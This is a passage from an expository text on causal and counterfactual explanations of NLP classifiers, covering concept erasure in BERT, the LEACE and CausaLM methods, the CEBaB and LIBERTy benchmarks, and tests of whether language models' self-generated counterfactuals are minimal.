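Probes detected phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did no harm. BERT may still use it in earlier layers, since these results cover only the final layer. Removing coarse part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT probably relies on it. In a version of the experiment that hid the word BERT had to predict, removing part of speech cut accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT predicted "rotate" and "say" in place of words like "and" and "of".

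The result for grammatical role is much weaker. Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of 768 directions, but removing the same number of random directions did nearly as much damage. When they hid the word, both removals left accuracy at 4.7%, so by their own rule the result is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical role.

In another check, they gave BERT back the true value of the removed property and retrained its last layer. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical role, so removing grammatical role had taken out other information too. Even a full recovery doesn't prove that the procedure removed only the intended property, because retraining may compensate for other losses.

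### Training a model without the concept

Feder and colleagues give BERT extra training that removes one concept, the treated concept, and protects another, the control concept. In the Trump example, the treated concept could be the adjectives and the control concept the politician. The training minimizes this total:

L = L(hidden words) + L(next sentence) + L(control concept) − λ·L(treated concept)

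Each L measures the error on one prediction task, and λ sets the weight of the last one. Because of the minus sign, training pushes BERT toward representations from which the treated concept is hard to predict, while a small predictor attached to BERT is trained to predict that concept.

Feder and colleagues then train one classifier on ordinary BERT representations and another on the altered ones. To measure the effect on a text, they add up the absolute differences between the probabilities the two classifiers give each label. If the first classifier gives three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

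They tested the method on short, templated sentences about people's moods, where they could find the true effect of gender or race by swapping names and pronouns. They also varied how strongly gender or race was associated with the mood "joy" in the training data. The last column of the table covers the repeated projection that Elazar and colleagues used, which protects no control concept.

| Concept | Link with "joy" in training | True effect | *CausaLM* | Repeated projection |
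|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | None | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Moderate | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 |
| Gender | Strong | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | None | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | Moderate | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 |
| Race | Strong | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

*CausaLM* was never off by more than 0.04, although that is a large error when the true effect is 0.014. It estimated the effects of deleting adjectives from product and film reviews as 0.385, 0.351 and 0.603, close to the true effects of 0.397, 0.376 and 0.634. Repeated projection greatly exaggerated every effect in the table. Feder and colleagues suggest that this is because it also removes information about the control concept. The large number of directions removed may have contributed too, as it did for grammatical role.

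*CausaLM* compares the original classifier with a new one trained on different representations, so even an accurate estimate is about what a classifier would have learned if it could not detect the concept, which is slightly different from our original question. Suppose the original relies on a person's first name, but the pronouns would have served equally well. If the altered representation kept the pronouns and lost the name, the new classifier could learn to use the pronouns and give the same labels. The measured effect would be close to zero even though the original had relied on the name. This is another case of preemption, with the pronouns as the backup cause, like Billy's rock.

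The contrast case also differs. Swapping a woman's name for a man's tests the effect of "a woman rather than a man", while removing gender from the representation tests the effect of "a woman rather than a person of unknown gender". These effects needn't be equal. To test the first contrast in a representation, one has to change the encoded gender from woman to man.

### What a projection has to remove

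Repeated projection can remove far more than necessary. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) work out exactly what must be removed to prevent any linear predictor from detecting a concept.

Let X be the representation of a review, and let Z be 1 if the review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it. A linear predictor computes b + w·X and converts the result into a probability q that Z is 1. If w = 0, q is the same for every review. Erasure succeeds if no other w predicts Z better.

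For cross-entropy, the usual measure of error, the slope of the average error as w changes is E[(q − Z)X], where E means the average over texts. The best constant guess is q = p, the share of reviews that praise the service. At that point the slope is:

E[(p − Z)X] = pE[X] − E[ZX] = −Cov(X, Z)

If the covariance is not zero, a small change in w lowers the error, so some linear predictor beats the constant one. If the covariance is zero, the slope of the error is zero at the constant predictor. The error is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of w, so this point is its minimum and no linear predictor can do better. Belrose and colleagues prove that zero covariance prevents any linear predictor from beating the constant one under every convex measure of error, and extend the result to concepts with more than two values.

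The covariance also has a simple meaning:

Cov(X, Z) = P(Z=1)(E[X | Z=1] − E[X])

Cov(X, Z) is zero exactly when reviews that praise the service have the same average representation as reviews that criticise it. We can make the averages equal by multiplying X by a projection matrix P that sends the vector Cov(X, Z) to zero, because Cov(PX, Z) = P·Cov(X, Z).

Suppose each representation has only two numbers, averaging (0, 2) for praise and (0, −3) for criticism. The averages differ only in the second number, so we erase the concept by setting that number to zero. In a real representation, the difference usually involves all 768 numbers, but for a two-valued concept it is still a single direction. Elazar and colleagues removed 36 directions to erase information about whether a word starts a phrase, also a two-valued property.

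Of the many projections that meet the condition, the one in *LEACE* makes the smallest average squared change to the representation. *LEACE* also includes a procedure that erases a concept at each layer of a network in turn. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a later method called SPLINCE also makes the concept undetectable to linear predictors, but preserves the covariance between the representation and the label the classifier has to predict. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives both methods as special cases of a more general framework.

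### From erasing a concept to replacing its value

Lemberger and Saillenfest start from this result. The projection gives them the two parts of their causal model, a kept part without linear information about the concept and a remaining part. To change the concept to a new value, they leave the kept part unchanged and replace the text's remaining part with one predicted from the kept part. They make this prediction with a linear regression fitted to the training texts that have the new value.

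In the two-number example, the first number is the kept part. Suppose that, among reviews praising the service, the regression predicts the second number as 2 plus half the first. A critical review with the representation (2, −1) then becomes (2, 3), since 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.

Now suppose that the classifier labels a review positive if its two numbers add up to more than 2.5. The original adds up to 1, so it is labeled negative. Erasing the concept gives (2, 0), which is still negative, but replacing it gives (2, 3), which is positive. The criticism of the service therefore changed the label compared with praise, but not compared with having no linear information about the service. Someone who asks why the review was labeled negative would need to say which comparison they mean.

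### How good the replacements are

Lemberger and Saillenfest first tested the method on EEEC+, which extends the data of Feder and colleagues and contains 40,000 short texts about people's moods. They could edit these texts by swapping names and pronouns, then compare the classifier's output for the edited text with its output for the changed vector. Every effect and distance in the table is half the sum of the absolute differences between label probabilities.

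| Concept | Linked with mood in training? | Vector and edited text get the same label | True effect of the edit | Estimated effect | Distance between outputs for vector and edited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | No | 83% | 0.159 | 0.013 | 0.158 |
| Gender | Yes | 72% | 0.225 | 0.280 | 0.237 |
| Race | No | 83% | 0.161 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Race | Yes | 74% | 0.192 | 0.211 | 0.228 |

When the training data linked the concept with mood, the estimated effects were roughly the right size. Without that link, the method missed about nine tenths of the true effect. The edits still changed the classifier's outputs, though Lemberger and Saillenfest expected a low estimate in this case because the classifier had no reason to learn a bias. The outputs probably changed because each edit replaces one particular name with another, such as "Heidi" with "Hugh", and the classifier reacts to the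 names themselves. A regression that captures what texts about men have in common can't reproduce the effect of a particular name.

The last column is more troubling. The true effect is the distance between the outputs for the original text and the edited text. In the first and third rows, the output from the changed vector is no closer to the output for the edited text than the original output is, and in the other two rows it is further away. On average, then, the original output predicts the output for the edited text at least as well as the output from the changed vector does.

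The estimates did track the true effects for many individual texts. When training linked gender with mood, the correlation between the two was above 0.75 among the 66% of texts whose vectors best matched those of the edited versions. But Lemberger and Saillenfest could identify those texts only by using the edited versions, which a user of the method wouldn't normally have.

The experiments also used CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews in which people had rewritten one aspect at a time. The classifier predicts a rating from one to five stars. The table shows how much the average rating rose when an aspect changed from negative to positive.

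| Aspect | Human edits | Changed vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.83 | 2.15 |
| Service | 1.36 | 2.02 |
| Ambiance | 1.24 | 1.73 |
| Noise | 0.73 | 0.53 |

The method correctly ranked the effect of food as largest and that of noise as smallest. But it overestimated the effect of service by about half, perhaps because reviewers who like the service tend to like other things about the restaurant too.

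The third test used about 400,000 online biographies, which a classifier sorted into 28 occupations. Lemberger and Saillenfest changed the gender in the representation of each biography and looked for wrong labels that became right. Among the people it labelled correctly after the change, the classifier had originally labelled 38% of male interior designers as architects and 11% of female surgeons as physicians. Eight of the ten pairs of occupations that an earlier study had found by swapping gendered words also appeared in their results. This overlap is encouraging, although they note that swapping gendered words leaves other words associated with gender in place.

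These results are fairly direct answers to contrastive why questions. If someone asks why the classifier labelled a woman a physician rather than a surgeon, and an edit meant to change only her gender in the representation corrects the label, her gender is a good candidate for the answer. The strength of that answer depends on whether the edit changed anything else.

### Whether the result is Pearl's counterfactual

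Lemberger and Saillenfest claim that the changed vector is the expected value of a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. In their causal model, the remaining part equals the regression's prediction plus the background term for the concept's value. After abduction, the term for the new value is still random and has a mean of zero. The counterfactual's expected value is therefore the regression's prediction, which is 3 in the example.

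So the claim is correct if the causal model is. But that model relies on the assumption, among other things, that the concept does not affect the kept part, and the projection only ensures that this part has the same average for each value of the concept. Lemberger and Saillenfest assume that it also has the same spread, and that the representation follows a normal distribution for each value of the concept. If the concept does affect the kept part, a counterfactual in Pearl's sense would have to change that part too.

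Their model also includes no common cause of the concept and the rest of the text. In real reviews, a badly run restaurant may get complaints about both the food and the service. The regression then captures only an association, because it describes reviews that happen to praise the service. A counterfactual must describe what this review would have been like if the service alone had been better.

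The separate background terms also matter. Suppose the regression for critical reviews is −3 + 0.5 times the kept part. It predicts −2 for our review, whose actual value is −1, so the review is slightly less critical than expected. If the same background term applied to both values of the concept, this difference of 1 would carry over and the new vector would be (2, 4). With separate terms, it is (2, 3). Lemberger and Saillenfest reject a shared term because it would impose a fixed geometric relation between the two vectors, which nothing about how people write would justify. But their choice has the odd result that a mild complaint and a furious one with the same kept part turn into the same counterfactual.

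Finally, an average of possible vectors needn't be a possible vector, just as an average of whole numbers needn't be a whole number. The output for the average vector may also differ from the average of the outputs. Lemberger and Saillenfest tried drawing random vectors from the distribution instead, but this did not significantly improve the results on EEEC+.

### Traces that remain and concepts that disappear

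Equal averages do not remove every trace of a concept. Suppose that, after a projection, one number is always −1 or 1 for texts about women and always −2 or 2 for texts about men, with each value equally common. Both averages are zero, so no linear predictor beats a constant guess. But a rule that ignores the sign can identify the gender every time, and later layers of a neural network can learn such rules. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. (In this test, BERT could see the words.)

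Even linear scores can keep some information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that they can still be useful for ranking when the group averages are equal. If three texts about women score −1, −1 and 2 while all texts about men score 0, the averages are equal, but a randomly chosen text about a woman scores lower than one about a man two times in three.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes erasing a concept across all texts from erasing it within each class of the main task. Suppose that, along one direction of the representation, positive reviews that praise the service average 1 and those that criticise it average −1, while the figures are reversed for negative reviews. If the four groups are equally large, praise and criticism of the service have the same overall average, so a projection has nothing to remove. But the concept is still easy to detect if the review's class is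 known.

The opposite error is removing too much. If most reviews that praise the service also praise the food, the difference between the average representations reflects both. A projection that erases service then also erases part of the information about food, and either loss may explain a change in the label. *CausaLM* reduces this problem by protecting control concepts, but researchers have to know which concepts to protect and have labels for them. A method can make both errors, leaving non-linear traces of service while removing linear information about food.

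### From a vector back to words

A reader can't check a list of 768 numbers for unwanted changes as they could an edited review, so Lemberger and Saillenfest tried turning changed vectors back into words. They used GloVe, an older system that gives each word a fixed vector. They changed the gender in a word's vector, then searched 150,000 words for the one with the closest vector.

Many of the results are as hoped: "king" became "queen", "bridesmaids" became "groomsmen" and "heir" became "heiress". Others changed more than gender, as when "dress" became "jersey", "madonna" became "jesus" and "feminist" became "marxist". Lemberger and Saillenfest chose the examples for their obvious association with a gender, so the list doesn't show how often the method works. The search also always returns some word, even when the vector is far from all of them.

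Finding a whole review that matches the vector is much harder, because nobody can list every possible review and search for the nearest. A program could write a review to match, but we would then have to run the language model on it and check that it produced nearly the same numbers. Even if no text produces them, the classifier still labels the vector. The statement "if the representation had been (2, 3), the label would have been positive" is true, but there may be no possible review with that representation.

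### Attention and surgical interventions

Many language models contain attention layers, which give each word a weight that controls how much it contributes to the next stage of the computation. Researchers often present the words with the highest weights as an explanation of the output. Two studies from 2019 tested such explanations by changing the weights. Jain and Wallace could sometimes scramble the weights without affecting the output, and Serrano and Smith could sometimes set more than 90% of them to zero without affecting it.

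Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, assess these studies using Woodward's account of causal explanation. On this account, an intervention must be surgical, meaning it changes the suspected cause without affecting the outcome by some other route. They conclude that attention layers over text can't provide causal explanations. They argue that only non-causal explanations are possible where surgical intervention fails, and recommend that researchers consult philosophical theories of non-causal explanation.

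The conclusion seems too strong if it is about the weights themselves. Anyone with access to a trained network can overwrite its attention weights and run it with its other settings unchanged, which gives a true counterfactual about that network. It is less clear what we can infer from this about the original output. Wiegreffe and Pinter, also in 2019, objected that the attention weights and the rest of the network learn together, so changing only the weights can produce combinations that training would not. An unchanged output also doesn't show that a weight played no part, because another route through the network may have been enough, as with "bland" and "rude" in review B.

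The demand that interventions be surgical matters even more for concepts. We can change one direction in a representation precisely, but we can't be sure that the direction encodes only gender. If it doesn't, the experiment still shows that changing the direction changed the output, but "because she is a woman" may be the wrong description of the cause.

Grimsley and colleagues' non-causal explanations would count against the weak version of the claim only if they also contained no counterfactual information. The attention studies provide no such case, because they judged explanations by what the network would have done with different weights.

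## Benchmarks in which the right answer is known

Edits to a text and changes to a representation both lead to claims such as "the service mattered more than the food". To check such a claim, researchers need to know how much each concept matters to the classifier. They can measure this with a benchmark, a collection of paired texts in which one text of each pair shows what the other would have been with one concept changed. They run the classifier on both texts and compare the change in its output with the effect that an explanation method reported.

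### How to score an explanation

Suppose a review complains about the food and the service, and a classifier gives it a 0.80 probability of being negative. If the reviewer had praised the food but still complained about the service, the probability would have been 0.25, an effect of 0.25 − 0.80 = −0.55. If only the service had been praised, it would have been 0.70, an effect of −0.10. An explanation method that reports −0.40 for food and −0.50 for service is off by 0.15 and 0.40, and it wrongly ranks service as more important than food.

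A method with a larger average error can still get the order right. For example, one that reports −0.80 and −0.45 is off by 0.25 and 0.35, which is slightly worse on average, but it correctly puts food first.

These are individual concept effects, because they concern one review. Researchers also measure average concept effects. If a concept C changes from c to c′, the definitions are:

- Individual effect = f(x′) − f(x)
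- Average effect = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

Here f is the classifier's output, x is the actual text, and x′ is the text that would have existed if the concept had been c′ and the background the same. E is the average over all texts that could have arisen. If praising the food lowered the probability by 0.3 in half of all reviews and raised it by 0.3 in the rest, the average effect would be zero, even though the praise mattered in every review. The average effect is on the intervention level of Pearl's ladder, while the individual effect, which is needed to answer why one review got its label, is on the counterfactual level.

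When a classifier has more than two labels, the effect is a list of numbers, one for each label. The benchmarks below compare the true list with the reported one by straight-line distance, difference in direction and difference in overall size, and average the results. An error of 0 is perfect.

### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

In 2022 Eldar Abraham and colleagues released CEBaB, the set of restaurant reviews on which Lemberger and Saillenfest later tested their changed vectors. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) describe in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* how people rewrote real reviews from the booking site OpenTable to change one concept, for example from good service to bad. The concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each can be positive, negative or neutral, which makes 24 possible changes. Five people gave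 each text a star rating. Gat and colleagues used a training set of 1,463 texts, a development set of 1,672 and a test set of 1,688.

Abraham and colleagues included a very simple method for comparison, called Approx. To estimate the effect of better service on a review, it looks for another real review that praises the service and matches the first on food, ambiance and noise. It then compares the classifier's outputs for the two. According to Gat and colleagues, Approx did better than all seven other methods that Abraham and colleagues tested. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) say only that many popular methods often did no better than Approx.

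This technique is called matching, and it is what Lipton's doctor does when he compares Smith with Jones. It estimates a counterfactual from the difference between two actual cases, without editing either one. How well it works depends on how alike the cases are in other respects.

### Rewrites by language models

Gat and colleagues used CEBaB to compare matching with rewriting. They asked ChatGPT to rewrite reviews by changing one concept and leaving the others alone. They also trained T5, a much smaller language model, on pairs of reviews and human rewrites. They tested six existing matching methods and one of their own, which learns to judge similarity from ChatGPT's rewrites. They used these methods to explain five models that predict star ratings: three small ones trained on CEBaB and two versions of Llama 2.

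The rewriting methods had much lower errors than the others. T5 had an average error of 0.28, and ChatGPT had 0.30 with three examples in the prompt and 0.32 with none. The new matching method had 0.52 and Approx had 0.58. A method that picked any review with the right value for the changed concept, ignoring everything else, had 0.66.

Averaging over ten matches per review instead of one reduced every matching method's error, to 0.46 for the new method, 0.49 for Approx and 0.54 for random choice. Random choice with ten matches beat Approx with one. Much of the error in matching seems to come from quirks of individual reviews, which averaging removes, and choosing matches carefully helps less than one might expect.

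### Getting the order right

Gat and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation must at least rank concepts correctly by their effect on the model, a property they call order-faithfulness. If a method ranks gender above experience in a hiring model, then changing gender should affect the model's output more than changing experience does. A method can pass this test without estimating the size of each effect accurately, so importance scores on any scale can be compared with the true effects.

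They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always pass, while any method that uses only observed data, without causal assumptions, can fail. A simple example makes the second claim plausible. Suppose the reviews in a dataset criticise the food if and only if they criticise the service. A classifier that responds only to food and another that responds only to service then label every review identically. A method that uses only the reviews and labels must rank the concepts the same way for both classifiers, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

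The first part of the proof assumes that the classifier's average output on the approximate counterfactuals equals its average output under a real intervention. This is a strong assumption, and a user would want to know whether a language model's rewrites satisfy it.

Treating the order as a test of answers to "why?" also raises a difficulty. Suppose a review criticises both the food and the service, and either complaint is enough for a negative label. As with review B, changing either one alone then has zero effect, the same as changing a concept that the classifier ignores, such as noise. A method that named food and service as the reasons for the label would lose marks for ranking them above noise. The benchmarks rest on the assumption that the right answer is the effect of changing one concept, so a good score on them can't show that why questions are counterfactual questions.

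### Texts from a known causal model

A human rewrite is only a guess at what the reviewer would have written. Toker and colleagues avoid the guess by inventing the process that produces the texts. They write a structural causal model for the concepts, and GPT-4o turns the concepts into prose:

1. The equations generate a value for each concept from its causes and a random background term.
2. The researchers pick a persona, which is a few facts about the supposed author, and a template, usually an outline based on a real text.
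3. GPT-4o writes the text. They turn off its random choices, so that the same instructions should always produce the same text.
4. To make the counterfactual, they change one concept and recompute the concepts that depend on it, using the same background terms. GPT-4o then writes a new text with the same persona and template.

This is Pearl's procedure of abduction, action and prediction, with the difference that nobody has to infer the background, because the researchers recorded it.

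LIBERTy has three datasets, with texts of just over 300 words on average:

- Workplace violence: an interview with a nurse, from which the classifier predicts whether she will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence. The causal model is adapted from a study of nurses in Minnesota. There are 1,317 pairs of texts.
- Disease detection: a post on a medical forum, from which the classifier diagnoses migraine, sinusitis or influenza. There are 932 pairs.
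- CV screening: a job applicant's personal statement, which the classifier grades on a three-point scale. There are 998 pairs.

In the disease data, the disease causes the symptoms. Removing a symptom from a post may change the classifier's diagnosis, but in the causal model the patient would still have the same disease. So "why did the classifier predict migraine?" and "why does she have a migraine?" have different answers, even though the dataset links them closely.

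### Which methods came closest

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5 on the generated texts and prompted Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without further training. The table shows each method's error and the share of comparisons in which it ordered the effects of two changes correctly. Guessing would order about half the comparisons correctly if there were no ties.

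| Method | Error | Right order | Error for DeBERTa | Error for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Matching, predicted concept values (Approx) | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Matching, general similarity of texts | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Matching, DeBERTa without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
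| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| *LEACE* (disease data and trained models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 | – |

The best method measures similarity with a DeBERTa model trained on the same task as the classifiers. Its lead is large when the model being explained is also a trained DeBERTa but small for GPT-4o, so some of its success may come from the resemblance between the two models. On the CVs, however, rewriting had the lowest error for GPT-4o, at 0.43 compared with 0.50 for the best matching method.

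Toker and colleagues also ranked the concepts by their average effects over a whole dataset. The best matching method got 85% of these comparisons right, compared with 61% for rewriting and 41% for ConceptSHAP, which gives each concept a Shapley value.

Rewriting thus went from first place on CEBaB to nearly last on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues think it did well on CEBaB because language models and people both change as little as possible when they edit, so methods that imitated human editors scored highly. The success of T5, which had trained on human rewrites, fits this explanation. They think rewriting fails on LIBERTy because Gemini has to guess how a change in one concept affects the others.

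The disease data cast doubt on the last point. Only two of the seven symptoms in that dataset affect another symptom, so Gemini has little to infer, yet rewriting had its highest error there (0.67, against 0.52 on the CVs and 0.47 on the interviews). Giving Gemini more information about the causal links didn't help much. Four prompts tested on the CVs all gave errors between 0.54 and 0.59. A more likely cause is that GPT-4o wrote all the correct answers. Matching finds other texts by GPT-4o, while rewriting relies on Gemini's edits, which may differ from what GPT-4o would have written.

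### Would a degree have brought more experience?

If an applicant had a better education, she might also have had more relevant work experience. When researchers change her education, they can let her experience change with it, which gives the total effect, or hold her experience and everything else fixed, which gives the direct effect. LIBERTy measures the total effect, but Gat and colleagues note that also holding the intermediate concepts fixed gives the direct effect. The distinction matters little in CEBaB because none of its four concepts causes another.

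Two equations from the CV model show how much can depend on this choice:

- Experience = 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + background
- Quality = 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + background

The model rounds both results to 0, 1 or 2. Education is 0 for high school and 1 for a bachelor's degree, and a quality of 0 means "not recommended" while 1 means "potential hire". Suppose a classifier has learned the quality equation exactly. An applicant in the middle age group (1) has a high school education and no certificates or volunteering. Her background terms are −0.1 for experience and 0 for quality. Her experience is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which rounds to 0, so her quality is 0 and the classifier labels her "not recommended".

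Was that because she has no degree? We give her a bachelor's degree, and assume that she still has no certificates or volunteering.

| | Experience | Quality before rounding | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| As she is | 0 | 0.0 | Not recommended |
| Degree, experience held fixed | 0 | 0.3 | Not recommended |
| Degree, experience allowed to follow | 1 | 0.6 | Potential hire |

The degree makes no difference if her experience is held fixed, but it does if her experience follows from her education. Both counterfactuals are true of the same applicant and classifier. Gender is an even clearer case, because in this model it affects quality only through education. Changing an applicant's gender with all else fixed never changes her quality, but the total effect of gender, through education, can be large enough to change it.

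Naming a contrast case doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because "Why was she not recommended rather than a potential hire?" still leaves open what to hold fixed. Van Fraassen's mechanic and town planner disagreed about the road accident in the same way. Someone who wants to know what in the text affected the classifier's output probably wants everything else held fixed, and someone who wonders whether they should have gone to university probably doesn't. This counts against the strong version of the claim, that a why question means the same as some particular counterfactual question, unless its defenders add that the listener must first work out which counterfactual the speaker has in mind. It doesn't affect the weak version, since both answers are counterfactual.

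### How sensitive are the models to race, gender and age?

The same ambiguity affects one of the main findings about LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues measured each model's sensitivity to a concept by adding up the absolute changes in the model's label probabilities. They report that Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o are less sensitive than the trained models, particularly to demographic concepts, and suggest that deliberate training against bias is the reason. The last column shows the concept's effect on the true label in the causal model.

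| Dataset and concept | DeBERTa | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: race | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Violence: gender | 1.19 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 1.27 |
| Violence: age | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| Violence: department | 0.60 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Violence: years as a nurse | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| CVs: race | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| CVs: gender | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
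| CVs: age | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| CVs: education | 1.30 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1.36 |

The results don't fully fit that explanation. On the interviews, Llama is about equally sensitive to every concept, so it doesn't seem to treat demographic ones differently. GPT-4o is the most sensitive to race of the five models there, and it is less sensitive to years of nursing than to age. It was also never trained on these datasets, so there is no reason to expect it to reproduce their effects.

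More importantly, these are total effects. In the causal model for the interviews, race influences which department a nurse works in, and GPT-4o responds strongly to the department, so its 0.72 for race may come mostly from the department. In the CV data, changing an applicant's race may change her education, so the 0.42 doesn't show that GPT-4o would treat two otherwise identical applicants differently, which is the usual question in a discrimination case. Testing that would require changing race and holding everything else fixed. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o also date from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

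### What each kind of text leaves in doubt

CEBaB's editors rewrote real reviews, but nobody can check their versions against what the original reviewers would have written. An editor who changes a review to say the service was good may also soften the complaint about the food, or leave in an angry tone that no satisfied customer would use. The benchmark then measures the effect of the editor's changes, which may differ from the effect of the concept.

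LIBERTy's counterfactuals are correct by construction, but only for a world in which GPT-4o writes every text. In one example, Toker and colleagues changed an applicant's socioeconomic background from low to medium. The new statement also says that she has taken opportunities to lead teams and increased client engagement, neither of which was in the original. LIBERTy counts these additions as part of the effect of her background, because changing the background in GPT-4o's instructions produced them. Most people would say that the benchmark had changed her achievements too. If a classifier then rates her more highly, "because of her socioeconomic background" is a misleading explanation.

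Toker and colleagues asked 13 people to check samples of the texts. The checkers found 94% of the concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the CVs. They rated the pairs 4.4 out of 5 on average for whether the same person could have written both in a parallel world. This is good evidence that the texts are believable, though a believable pair may still differ in more than the intended concept.

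Toker and colleagues reply that a benchmark for explanations needn't resemble the real world, since an explanation only has to be true of the classifier. They are right about scoring, but rewriting did better than matching on CEBaB and worse on LIBERTy, so a method's score on invented texts may be a poor guide to how well it will explain a classifier's decisions on real ones.

### Looking for causes without changing anything

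Another approach infers causes from patterns in the classifier's output on unaltered texts. In *Explaining Model Behavior with Global Causal Analysis*, Robeer, Bex and colleagues studied a classifier that labels Reddit comments positive, negative, neutral or ambiguous. They described 5,027 comments by 24 features, such as the number of sentences, the number of words associated with joy and whether the comment contains an emoji. An algorithm then tested which features were statistically independent of each other and of the label, and drew a graph of the causal relations that fitted the results. The graph can also show that a feature and the label are related only through a hidden common cause.

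In the graph, arrows run to the label "positive" from the number of joyful words and the average pleasantness of the words. These arrows are claims about what would happen if somebody changed those features, although nobody did. The graph shows the association between emojis and the label as the result of a hidden common cause.

Without a known right answer, Robeer and colleagues had to check the graphs indirectly. They trained another program to predict the classifier's labels from the features. It did moderately well on "positive", with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 60 out of 100, and very badly on "ambiguous", with a score of 3. They also reran the analysis on random samples of 80% of the comments and found nearly the same connections each time. This check doesn't compare the directions of the arrows, so a graph could pass even if the same arrow pointed the wrong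 way in every sample.

Robeer and colleagues' two graphs contradict each other. In the graph for all four labels, emojis are independent of the label, but in the other graph, they are associated with whether a comment gets the label "positive". If emojis were independent of the four-way label, they would also be independent of whether that label is "positive". At least one of the graphs must therefore be wrong, perhaps because the statistical tests missed a weak association. Robeer and colleagues leave interventions to future work, but one could easily intervene by deleting the emojis from the comments and running the classifier again.

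## Tests of language models that explain themselves with counterfactuals

A general-purpose language model can label a review as positive or negative when asked, without special training. It can also answer questions about the label, including why it gave it, and follow the request "change this text so that you would answer differently". An edit that a model writes to explain its own prediction is called a self-generated counterfactual. It implies a claim that the change would have been enough to change that model's label, whereas an edit written by a separate model, as in FIZLE, is only a change to try out. If such claims were reliable, people could find out why a model gave a label by asking it, without running experiments.

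A model's claim that an edit would change its label is easy to check by giving the model the edited text and looking at the label. This has to be done in a new conversation that contains neither the original text nor the request for an edit, because a language model's output depends on everything in the conversation. If the conversation includes a request to make a review positive, the model may call the result positive because of the request. The counterfactual is about what label the model would have given if it had received the edited text in the first place, and a new conversation recreates that situation.

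Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, credit Andreas Madsen and colleagues (2024) with introducing self-generated counterfactuals. They add that Zahra Dehghanighobadi and colleagues (2025) found that the edits a model proposes usually change its answer. Neither Madsen's group nor Dehghanighobadi's measured whether the edits were larger than necessary.

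### Big edits that work and small edits that don't

To measure that, one has to know the smallest edit that would have worked, which is rarely possible with free text. Mayne and colleagues therefore used three tasks with so few possible inputs that they could run a model on all of them:

- Income: does a person of a given age and education earn more than $50,000? (1,920 inputs)
- House price: does a house with a given area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors cost more than $1.5 million? (1,600 inputs)
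- Heart disease: does a patient of a given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol level have it? (1,936 inputs)

The model's answers didn't have to be correct. With an answer for every input, the researchers could look up whether an edit changed the answer and which changed input would have been the nearest. They measured distance as the average change across the features, with each change divided by the feature's full range:

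d(z, z′) = (1/p) Σ |z_k − z′_k| / range_k

An edit's excess distance is its distance from the original minus the distance from the original to the nearest input that gets the other answer. Suppose a model classifies a house with 4,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors as below $1.5 million, and the nearest input that gets the other answer is the same house with 5,500 square feet, at a distance of 0.04. If the model proposes the largest house in the dataset as its edit, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.62 and the excess distance is 0.58.

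The researchers asked seven models for any edit that would change the answer. In a separate request, they asked for the smallest such edit and explained how to calculate the distance. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the seven models.

| Task | Request | Edits that changed the answer | Excess distance of those edits | Edits that were exactly the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
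| Income | Any edit | 89–100% | 0.06–0.16 | 0–20% |
| Income | Smallest edit | 10–67% | 0.01–0.03 | 4–32% |
| House price | Any edit | 78–100% | 0.30–0.42 | 0–0.2% |
| House price | Smallest edit | 10–40% | 0.01–0.07 | 7–24% |
| Heart disease | Any edit | 91–100% | 0.19–0.50 | 0–0.4% |
| Heart disease | Smallest edit | 19–34% | 0.01–0.07 | 10–19% |

When OpenAI's o3 could choose any edit, the edit changed its answer every time. But when it had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest possible house in 46% of cases. Such a counterfactual is true, but it gives almost no information about why the original house was below that price.

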